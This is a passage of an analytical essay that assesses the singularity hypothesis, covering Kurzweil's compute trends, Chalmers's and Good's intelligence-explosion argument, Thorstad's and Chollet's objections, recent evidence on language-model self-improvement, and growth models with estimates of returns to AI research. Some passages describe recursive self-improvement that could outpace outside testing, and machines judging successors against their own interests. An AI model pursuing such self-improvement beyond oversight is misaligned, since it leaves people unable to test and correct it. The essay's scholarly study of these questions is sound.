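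Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Kurzweil plots the best machine of its time, whereas Epoch's average gives more weight to Nvidia's expensive chips because companies buy so many of them. What counts as a "calculation" has also changed since the first machine on Kurzweil's graph, the German engineer Konrad Zuse's Z2. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that chips run about ten times faster when they switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and use circuits designed for them. AI developers benefit from this, but they cannot shorten the numbers many more times, because each number needs at least one bit. Epoch's newer series adjusts for the change.

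The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends Kurzweil. It argues that doubling times of two or three years are a poor guide to the future, because an updated version of his plot continues without a break from 1900 to 2023. The argument has some merit, since a study of one type of chip will miss the jump when a better type replaces it. But Kurzweil's 2024 figures include those jumps and still give a doubling time of 16 months. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing*, also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A single speed-up, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, could look like continuous acceleration on a chart of the whole century.

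### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Real growth tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Early data cannot show which curve a technology is on. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, the standard S-curve is only 1 per cent below the matching exponential, and at 10 per cent of its ceiling, it is 10 per cent below.

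Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies reach limits. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. In his view, a new paradigm takes over each time an old one reaches its limits. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each replaced an earlier technology, and he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

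The trend continued, though nanotubes contributed little to it. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes how the clock speeds of ordinary processors stalled in the mid-2000s because the chips could not get rid of the heat. Manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip instead, and GPUs and cloud computing kept costs falling, although more slowly from the mid-2010s. Kurzweil could reasonably call the GPU a new paradigm, even though it is still a silicon integrated circuit. But if anything that sustains the trend counts as a new paradigm, nobody can use the theory to predict whether a successor will arrive.

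One of Modis's own examples helps Kurzweil's case. US oil production seemed to have followed an S-curve to its peak in 1970, but it passed that peak in the 2010s after companies learned to extract oil from shale. New methods can therefore restart growth that looked finished. But the recovery took more than forty years, a delay that would make any forecast based on smooth doubling wrong.

The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that unending exponential growth becomes absurd if progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. On that schedule, progress would become infinite within 28 years, which is called a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's equation avoids this because its doubling times shrink more gradually. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a limit, but he thinks it lies beyond this century.

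Kurzweil's 2024 claim that the world has entered the "sharply steepening part" of the exponential curve is weaker. An exponential grows by the same percentage in every equal period, so it has no such part, and the place where it seems to bend upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

### More researchers for the same growth

A technology can keep doubling on schedule because the tools for improving it get better, or because more people work on it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to separate the two causes in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. For computer chips, they divided the total research spending of the companies involved by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could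 have hired.

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s, doubling roughly every two years. By 2014, keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by the same factor, halving about every ten years. The exact factor is debatable, since chip companies also research things like power consumption, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

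This is a serious problem for the second premise. If better computers made it easier to design the next ones, and nothing else changed, a fixed team would get faster with each generation. Chip designers do use better computers each time, so the feedback exists, but the problems became harder faster than the tools improved. As a result, the industry needed 18 teams to do what one team had done in the early 1970s. Self-reinforcing growth and growth from a larger workforce would both appear as a straight line on Kurzweil's graph, so the line is weak evidence for accelerating returns.

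Kurzweil would answer that growing resources are part of the law, because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. That is true of chips, but a workforce cannot grow faster than the population forever, and progress should slow when the workforce stops growing.

Chip research could still be a good investment on Bloom and his colleagues' figures. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistor counts. Returns that high would matter a great deal for AI self-improvement if AI systems could do the research.

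### Beyond computing

Kurzweil originally applied his law to all technology and to biological evolution. He listed milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web and found shorter and shorter gaps between them. The usual objection is that people remember the recent past in more detail, so they choose more milestones from it. If a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. A historian in the year 1000 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in his own lifetime.

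In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists of events from different authors, and they showed much the same pattern. This rules out the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but a bias toward recent events remains because all fifteen authors were looking back from about the same moment. The computing data are much better evidence, since calculations per second do not depend on anyone's sense of what was important.

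Biology is the best test of whether other fields improve exponentially as computing has. Kurzweil reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about 33,000-fold. Medicine has improved far more slowly. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a trend they called "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). The neuroscientist David Linden accuses Kurzweil of confusing biological data, which may accumulate exponentially, with biological insight, which Linden thinks grows only linearly. Clinical trials also take years, even with faster computers.

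Nanotechnology is further behind. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. In his 2024 book, he expects "maturing nanotechnology" in the 2030s. Linden doubts that the brain has room for such robots.

Even cheap computing has had less effect on the wider economy than the third premise suggests. *Halfway to the Singularity* calculates that US productivity grew by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984, but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019, when computers were far better. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is not holding productivity back. They think companies also need to invest in other things and reorganise their work before they benefit.

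### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity by extrapolating computing costs and guessing how much machine computation would disrupt human society, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. At that price, spending a trillion dollars a year on computing worldwide would add 10³⁵ calculations per second annually, a billion times the capacity he assigned to all human brains together. He did not explain why he chose that multiple.

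This calculation no longer gives 2045. At one doubling every 16 months from 2023, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in that year, one ten-millionth of the amount required. Kurzweil still keeps the date, and in the 2024 book he associates it with connecting human brains to AI, which he expects to extend people's minds "many millions-fold".

In 2001, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the design of the human brain. Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged this idea in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. This "complexity brake" slows the growth of understanding even as computers get faster.

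Kurzweil replied the same month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, that the brain's design cannot be as complex as Allen thought. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, most of them repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million. Only part of that describes the brain, so the trillions of connections in an adult brain must come from simpler patterns that repeat many times. He also denied that software was not improving. Computers solved one planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, and better algorithms contributed far more to the gain than better processors did.

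The genome's size limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can still be very hard to understand. A living cell must also carry out those instructions, and a newborn's brain needs years of experience to become an adult's. Allen and Greaves had the stronger argument in this exchange on the neuroscience.

### What generative AI confirmed

AI developers did not need to understand the brain. They trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and still know little about how the finished models work. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but machines still acquired many of the abilities that Allen and Greaves thought would depend on understanding the brain. Kurzweil's preferred route was wrong too, although he listed others. In the 2001 essay, he expected that during the 2010s computers would learn to read and understand documents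 on their own, and that people would then have them read all the world's literature. Apart from the timing, this is a fair description of how companies train language models.

Generative AI is good evidence for a modest version of the fourth premise. Kurzweil recalls the AI pioneer Frank Rosenblatt suggesting to him in 1964 that neural networks be built with many layers, before computers were powerful enough to do it properly. Between 1969 and 2016, by Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar rose 2.8 billion-fold, and networks with many layers began to solve problems that no other method had solved. Better algorithms and more data were also necessary, but the results would have been impossible on the computers of 1969.

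Generative AI provides much less evidence about accelerating returns. Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for only about a third of the growth in training compute that Aschenbrenner estimated, though the two estimates cover different periods. Most of the rest came from higher spending, which fits the version of Kurzweil's model in which the extra acceleration comes from rising budgets.

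The boom is also weak evidence that biology and nanotechnology will follow computing. Language models can help with research in both, but using AI to find a promising drug does not shorten the trial needed to test it.

Generative AI could eventually make the second premise hold, because it might supply researchers as well as tools. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep the same pace, and people take decades to raise and educate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a company could add researchers as quickly as it could add chips, and each improvement in the chips would let it run more AI researchers.

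## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good expected a fast-growing workforce of AI researchers who would also keep getting better, because each generation of machines would design a more capable one. This repeated improvement is the third meaning of "singularity".

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Chalmers adds that if people built the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, and since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself. This reasoning is sound, but an explosion might not follow, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Each machine may improve on the last by less and less, so even an endless series of improvements could add up to very little.

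### Chalmers's three premises

In 2010, Chalmers rewrote the argument so that sceptics would have to say which part of it they rejected. He qualified each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters":

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

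Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so many forecasts could fail without refuting his argument. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a ban on research. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because the argument would be almost trivial if defeaters included everything that might prevent a singularity. If AI systems turned out to be poor designers, for example, that would be a false premise rather than a defeater. He considered motives the most likely defeater. People might prevent the work, or machines might realise that creating successors was against their own interests.

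He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually simulate, and that if unthinking evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to produce it much faster. For the second premise, he argued that engineers would probably reach human-level AI by a method they could easily improve. Biological reproduction, by contrast, creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning was one of his examples of a method that people could extend, and developers have since improved language models many times by refining the same basic techniques.

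### Why the conclusion needs proportionality

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the machines are over 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. There is no explosion in this second case, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good reasoned.

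Chalmers notes that proportionality only needs to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he called proportionality the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles about his argument had focused on it.

Chalmers's reply also includes a parody that shows how much the argument depends on the assumption. A teacher in one of his audiences imagined a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce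 the gains. AI designers can change the machine's "brain", but this difference removes only one reason to expect the gains to shrink.

### The growth claim that Thorstad rejects

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues mainly against this growth assumption. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

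In one model that Bostrom proposed, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which the world's population becomes infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed long before then, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion people. Anyone who predicts an explosion must therefore explain why rapid growth would continue, as well as why it would start.

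Thorstad also argues that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is slow compared with Bostrom's model, but most people would find it astonishing. Even if Thorstad is entirely right to reject the fastest models, change could still be very rapid.

### Five reasons for doubt

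Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning it is implausible before anyone looks at the specific evidence. This argument concerns only the burden of proof. Readers who find Good's mechanism plausible will start with a higher probability and demand less evidence.

Thorstad's next reason is that ideas become harder to find, as they did in chip design. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and AI researchers would have to fish in the same pond as people. This is a good reason to think that machines would face the problem too. But more and better researchers could still make more discoveries for a while, and Thorstad acknowledges that AI researchers may learn faster and remember more. The explosion fails only if the difficulty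 of making discoveries grows faster than the research workforce improves, and he does not show that it would.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but could not speed up the rest, a ten-hour job would still take an hour. The acceleration would be limited to tenfold until somebody removed the bottleneck, though that would still fit a decade of research into a year. Thorstad points out that mining, building factories and generating electricity all take time, so bottlenecks are a more serious problem for an explosion that needs new hardware than for one driven by software.

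Physical limits will certainly end any explosion eventually. Chip designers already struggle with heat, the cost of factories and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers and most defenders of the argument accept that such limits rule out infinite intelligence. Thorstad would need to show that the limits lie close to the human level. Chalmers considers that unlikely because it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had recently come close to the best mind that physics allows.

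The last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

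This is good evidence that faster chips alone will not cause an explosion, but its implications for machines that design better algorithms are less clear. Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad challenges defenders of the singularity to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, but they could answer by choosing a different scale for the same results.

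None of the five reasons therefore rules out an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad does not claim otherwise. He presents them as placing a burden on its defenders. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working-paper version (Thorstad 2022) but "undersupported" in the published abstract, and his reasons justify only the weaker word.

### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was a comparison between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. A fairly small difference in ability led to an enormous difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad makes two objections. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it shows little about the hundredth generation of self-improving machines.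 Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And for proportionality to hold in design ability, Turing's machines would have to be good designers, which they were not. Both objections succeed, leaving the proportionality thesis with almost no direct evidence.

Bostrom's argument is harder to dismiss. In *Superintelligence*, he defined the rate at which intelligence grows as "optimization power", the design effort that goes into a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He suggested that recalcitrance might stay low because engineers could simplify a simulated brain, train a system on the entire Library of Congress or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect enough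 of them to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that systems might suddenly become able to apply their general reasoning to their own design. Thorstad fairly replies that Bostrom is restating the hope of an explosion here without adding evidence for it.

Bostrom's model reaches infinity in 18 months only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. As evidence, he said that computing capacity had historically doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

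On Bostrom's definition, hardware recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as he assumed. His formula uses the effort needed to add one more unit, while Thorstad's figure is for the effort needed to double the transistor count. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over this period, or grew roughly two-million-fold. With 18 times the research effort, the industry was adding about two million times as many transistors to a chip each year, so each researcher was adding about 100,000 times as many as before.

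Thorstad can still defend his conclusion by arguing that intelligence grows slowly, with every doubling of hardware adding the same fixed amount. If so, each unit of intelligence did come to require 18 times as much research effort. Bostrom's conclusion follows if intelligence is measured on the other scale, and neither has shown that his scale is the right one.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

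Many psychologists think people have a general intelligence, called *g*, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Critics think *g* is a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, as GPT-4's failures at long multiplication showed.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists measurement among the objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised in 2016. Walsh also objected that believers in the singularity treat the human level as a special threshold. A partial answer is that people design AI now, so the point at which a machine becomes a better designer than they are matters, even though a machine could reach it while still being worse than a child at other things. Chalmers allows that a self-improving process could begin well below the human level.

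Chalmers recognised that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He also offered a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers would have to be able to create systems proportionately better at programming. It also needs another ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to improve along with the first. Both abilities would then explode unless something prevented it.

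This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming ability. But it could fail in a second way, because programming ability might grow enormously without bringing much skill at making peace or running a hospital. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly such abilities are connected, though he expects enough connections to make an explosion interesting.

A single agreed scale would still help. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He created the ARC puzzles to test this, and Thorstad suggests them as one possible measure. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the puzzles could never show that a machine was 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. Until someone explains what such a multiple would mean, it is safer to discuss explosions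 in particular abilities.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet had already attacked the argument from another direction in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain would soon run into limits set by the other parts. Good, by contrast, had pictured intelligence as something inside a machine, which the machine could use to redesign itself. Chollet suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. He also argued that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities, and that adults do most of their thinking with languages, books and tools that other people created.

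Chollet added that science already improves itself recursively, because discoveries produce instruments and methods that lead to further discoveries. Yet in his view it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while consuming exponentially more resources.

Yudkowsky replied the following month in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He accepted that a mind needs an environment, but denied that this makes the quality of the brain unimportant. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn physics. People travelled to the Moon with brains that had evolved for life on the savannah, which suggests that a better brain can succeed in many environments it was never adapted to.

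Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. Culture is necessary for human intelligence, as Chollet's examples show, but the chimpanzee shows that it is not sufficient. Science is also an imperfect test of recursive self-improvement, because its discoveries have not given scientists better brains. But Chollet was right that an isolated mind could do little. A superhuman chip designer would still need a factory, and a superhuman biologist would have to wait for cells to grow.

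Language models have since narrowed the disagreement. Their developers train them on an enormous share of written culture, so they do not start out like a child alone in the wild. This supports Chollet's account of where intelligence comes from, but it also means machines can acquire culture very quickly and in as many copies as their owners can run. The remaining question is how far they can go beyond what people have already written, which requires ways to test new ideas.

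### Checking the premises against language models

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared Good's argument with the evidence from 2023 to 2025 and found "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He concluded that sixty years without recursive self-improvement should make people more sceptical that AI will soon cause an existential catastrophe. But Good predicted an explosion only after a machine surpassed people at designing machines, and for most of those sixty years no machine came close. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 is therefore a better test of his argument than the earlier decades are.

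El Louadi reports that self-improvement experiments produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Other research is mostly consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that language models often cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own supporting code, depends on external tests to identify which changes helped.

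He also argued that people controlled every stage of AI development and had invented every major new architecture. The claim about control is too strong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code and AI companies report that AI writes much of theirs. These examples are evidence that AI now helps develop AI, but not that the process can run without people or that each round of improvement makes the next one easier. People still choose the tests used to decide which changes count as improvements.

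El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they appear. One shows AI performance rising smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in training compute and a scaling law that assumes smooth progress, not from measured performance. The chart could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. Epoch AI, which combined actual test results, found that the best AI systems improved about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Investment also rose quickly in that period, so the speed-up does not prove self-improvement, but it contradicts the claim that progress had no turning point.

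The other chart compares rising research spending with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns, but the maximum score is 100, so a model that already scores about 90 cannot gain another 16 points. His stronger point is that companies have bought progress with ever larger budgets, which is why recent improvements cannot show how much AI would improve itself on a fixed budget.

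*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is one of two papers from that year that try to explain why self-improvement tends to stall. It considers a model that trains on its own output. The model stays the same if it reproduces its own patterns exactly, and it may drift or lose variety if it learns from a limited sample of its output. To improve, it needs a standard of success that does not come from imitating itself, such as a mathematical proof or a simulation. This conclusion is convincing for a model that trains only on its own text, but companies do not rely on such training. They can run a program to see whether it works, or train a small model to see whether a new method helps. It is harder to find tests that remain reliable as AI systems become more capable.

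Zhang and colleagues propose a different obstacle, based on von Neumann's idea that machines below a threshold of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. They suggest that the threshold for AI is introspection, meaning that a system must be able to simulate and evaluate its own workings to keep improving itself independently. They find only partial forms of this ability in current models.

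The proposal may apply to a system that rewrites itself, but Good's machine builds a successor, which is a different task. Human engineers have built better AI while understanding very little about how their own brains work. Chalmers gave much the same answer to an earlier critic who thought superhuman AI would require complete self-knowledge. He pointed out that machine learning can take a quite different route from the one that produced human intelligence.

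### The weakest version that survives

Critics have successfully challenged parts of the argument, but a modest version remains. Once AI systems can do most AI research, some of the improvements they discover will make them better at it. For a time, AI could then advance much faster than it would with human researchers alone.

This version requires only an ability to do AI research, not a single scale of intelligence. A lasting increase in the pace of progress would be enough, even if progress did not keep speeding up. The gains from each generation may shrink if the first few are large. Thorstad's objections mostly leave this possibility open. He allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes people "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

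Even if AI systems stopped designing more capable successors, their speed and numbers would still matter. Chalmers imagines a system that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. He thinks this would come close to a singularity without any further improvement in the design of minds. The example overstates what faster thinking could achieve, because the project also had to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have made a chemical plant run thousands of times faster. His point is much stronger for research that people can do mostly on computers.

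*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position after reviewing the philosophical criticism. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to affect safety. This would happen if AI companies made several years' worth of progress before outsiders had time to test the first year's systems, even if machines could never become as far superior to people as people are to mice.

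## The mathematics of self-improvement

Thorstad doubts that AI capability would grow at an accelerating rate for long, and Bostrom thought it might. Much of that disagreement comes down to the size of one number. Let A be a measure of AI capability, and suppose that AI systems do the research that raises it. A simple model of the feedback is

dA/dt = kA^r

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace and r is the strength of the feedback. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. When r is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast.

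The percentage growth rate in this model is proportional to A^(r − 1). If r is 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last, though capability still increases without limit. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. A then passes every finite level before a fixed date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

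### Jones's model with AI researchers

The size of r depends on how research works. Several recent models of AI self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors on the chip study, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures crowding. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad compares to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, growth is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population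 was growing.

AI could change this by supplying the researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the computing power a company devotes to AI research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L equals C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

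dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it down.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. When efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.41. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.81. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15 per cent with each doubling, and r is 1.2.

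Different authors use the letter r for different things. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for the returns to research, λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The threshold is 1 on both definitions, because λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ − β is above zero. In the example above, however, Ord's r is 1.2 and the returns to research are 1.67. Halving both exponents would leave the returns at 1.67 but reduce Ord's r to 1.1, and growth would accelerate much more slowly. The returns to research therefore determine whether growth accelerates in this model, but not how quickly.

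The derivation also leaves out intelligence. Because A is efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are less sure in their Epoch AI essay, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. More intelligent researchers might raise the returns to research, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and measuring output by intelligence would lower those returns.

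### An illustrative case

If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months, at which point the model diverges. If λ − β is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the sixth takes two years.

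Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because the systems have to wait for experiments. With λ − β at 0.2, progress accelerates as before for ten doublings, which take about 70 months and make the software 1,024 times as efficient. After that, every doubling takes three months.

| λ − β | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings | Model diverges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 months | 87 months | At about 93 months |
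| 0.2, but no doubling under 3 months | 70 months | 100 months | No |
| 0 | 120 months | 240 months | No |
| −0.2 | 242 months | 1,211 months | No |

The floor prevents the singularity but makes no difference for almost six years. Even with the floor, efficiency has improved about 200,000-fold by month 93, when the model without it reaches infinity. The sign of λ − β matters much more. When λ − β is −0.2, the first thousandfold improvement takes 20 years.

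### What researchers have estimated

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) contains some of the most careful estimates of the returns to software research. Its best data are for Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency, or how much less computation a newer version needs to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so the returns are about 0.83 (and Ord's r would be about 0.92). The estimate of 0.83 is slightly too low for an explosion, but its standard error is 0.15, so they could not rule out a value of 1.

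For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible returns, from 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using the single data point for each field.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Returns to research (λ/β) | 90 per cent range |
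|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012 to 2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 11 months | 2015 to 2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solving logical puzzles (SAT solvers) | 2 years | 1997 to 2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Optimising under constraints (linear programming) | 6.3 years | 1998 to 2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate is also shaky, because Erdil and colleagues based it on another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and on the assumption that hardware performance had doubled every two years.

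A quicker method is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish, this gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The method is reliable only when both rates have been steady for long enough, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. The estimate of roughly five doublings of transistor counts for each doubling of chip research uses the same method, so it could also be far from the true value.

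Choosing what to count as research effort is a bigger problem. A study could count only the people working on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and the two numbers may grow at very different rates. Effort may also follow progress, if people join a field because it looks promising. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US productivity data from Bloom's study, they could not reject the possibility that measured research effort had no effect at all. Productivity and research effort had risen so steadily together that 67 years of data were only as useful as about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Without separate estimates of the two exponents, researchers cannot predict how fast an explosion would be, even if they are confident that it would happen.

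Eth and Davidson concluded that returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI has automated the work. But they relied heavily on estimates by Erdil and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden also relied on those estimates in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They combined a range of returns with guesses about how much automation would initially speed up research (2 to 32 times) and how far software could improve before reaching its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). They estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it would make at least ten years' worth.

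A reader commenting on the paper's LessWrong version worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. The reader said half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. This is a fair criticism of the paper's precision, although explicit guesses are easier to challenge than the unstated ones in a verbal argument.

### If AI researchers must wait for experiments

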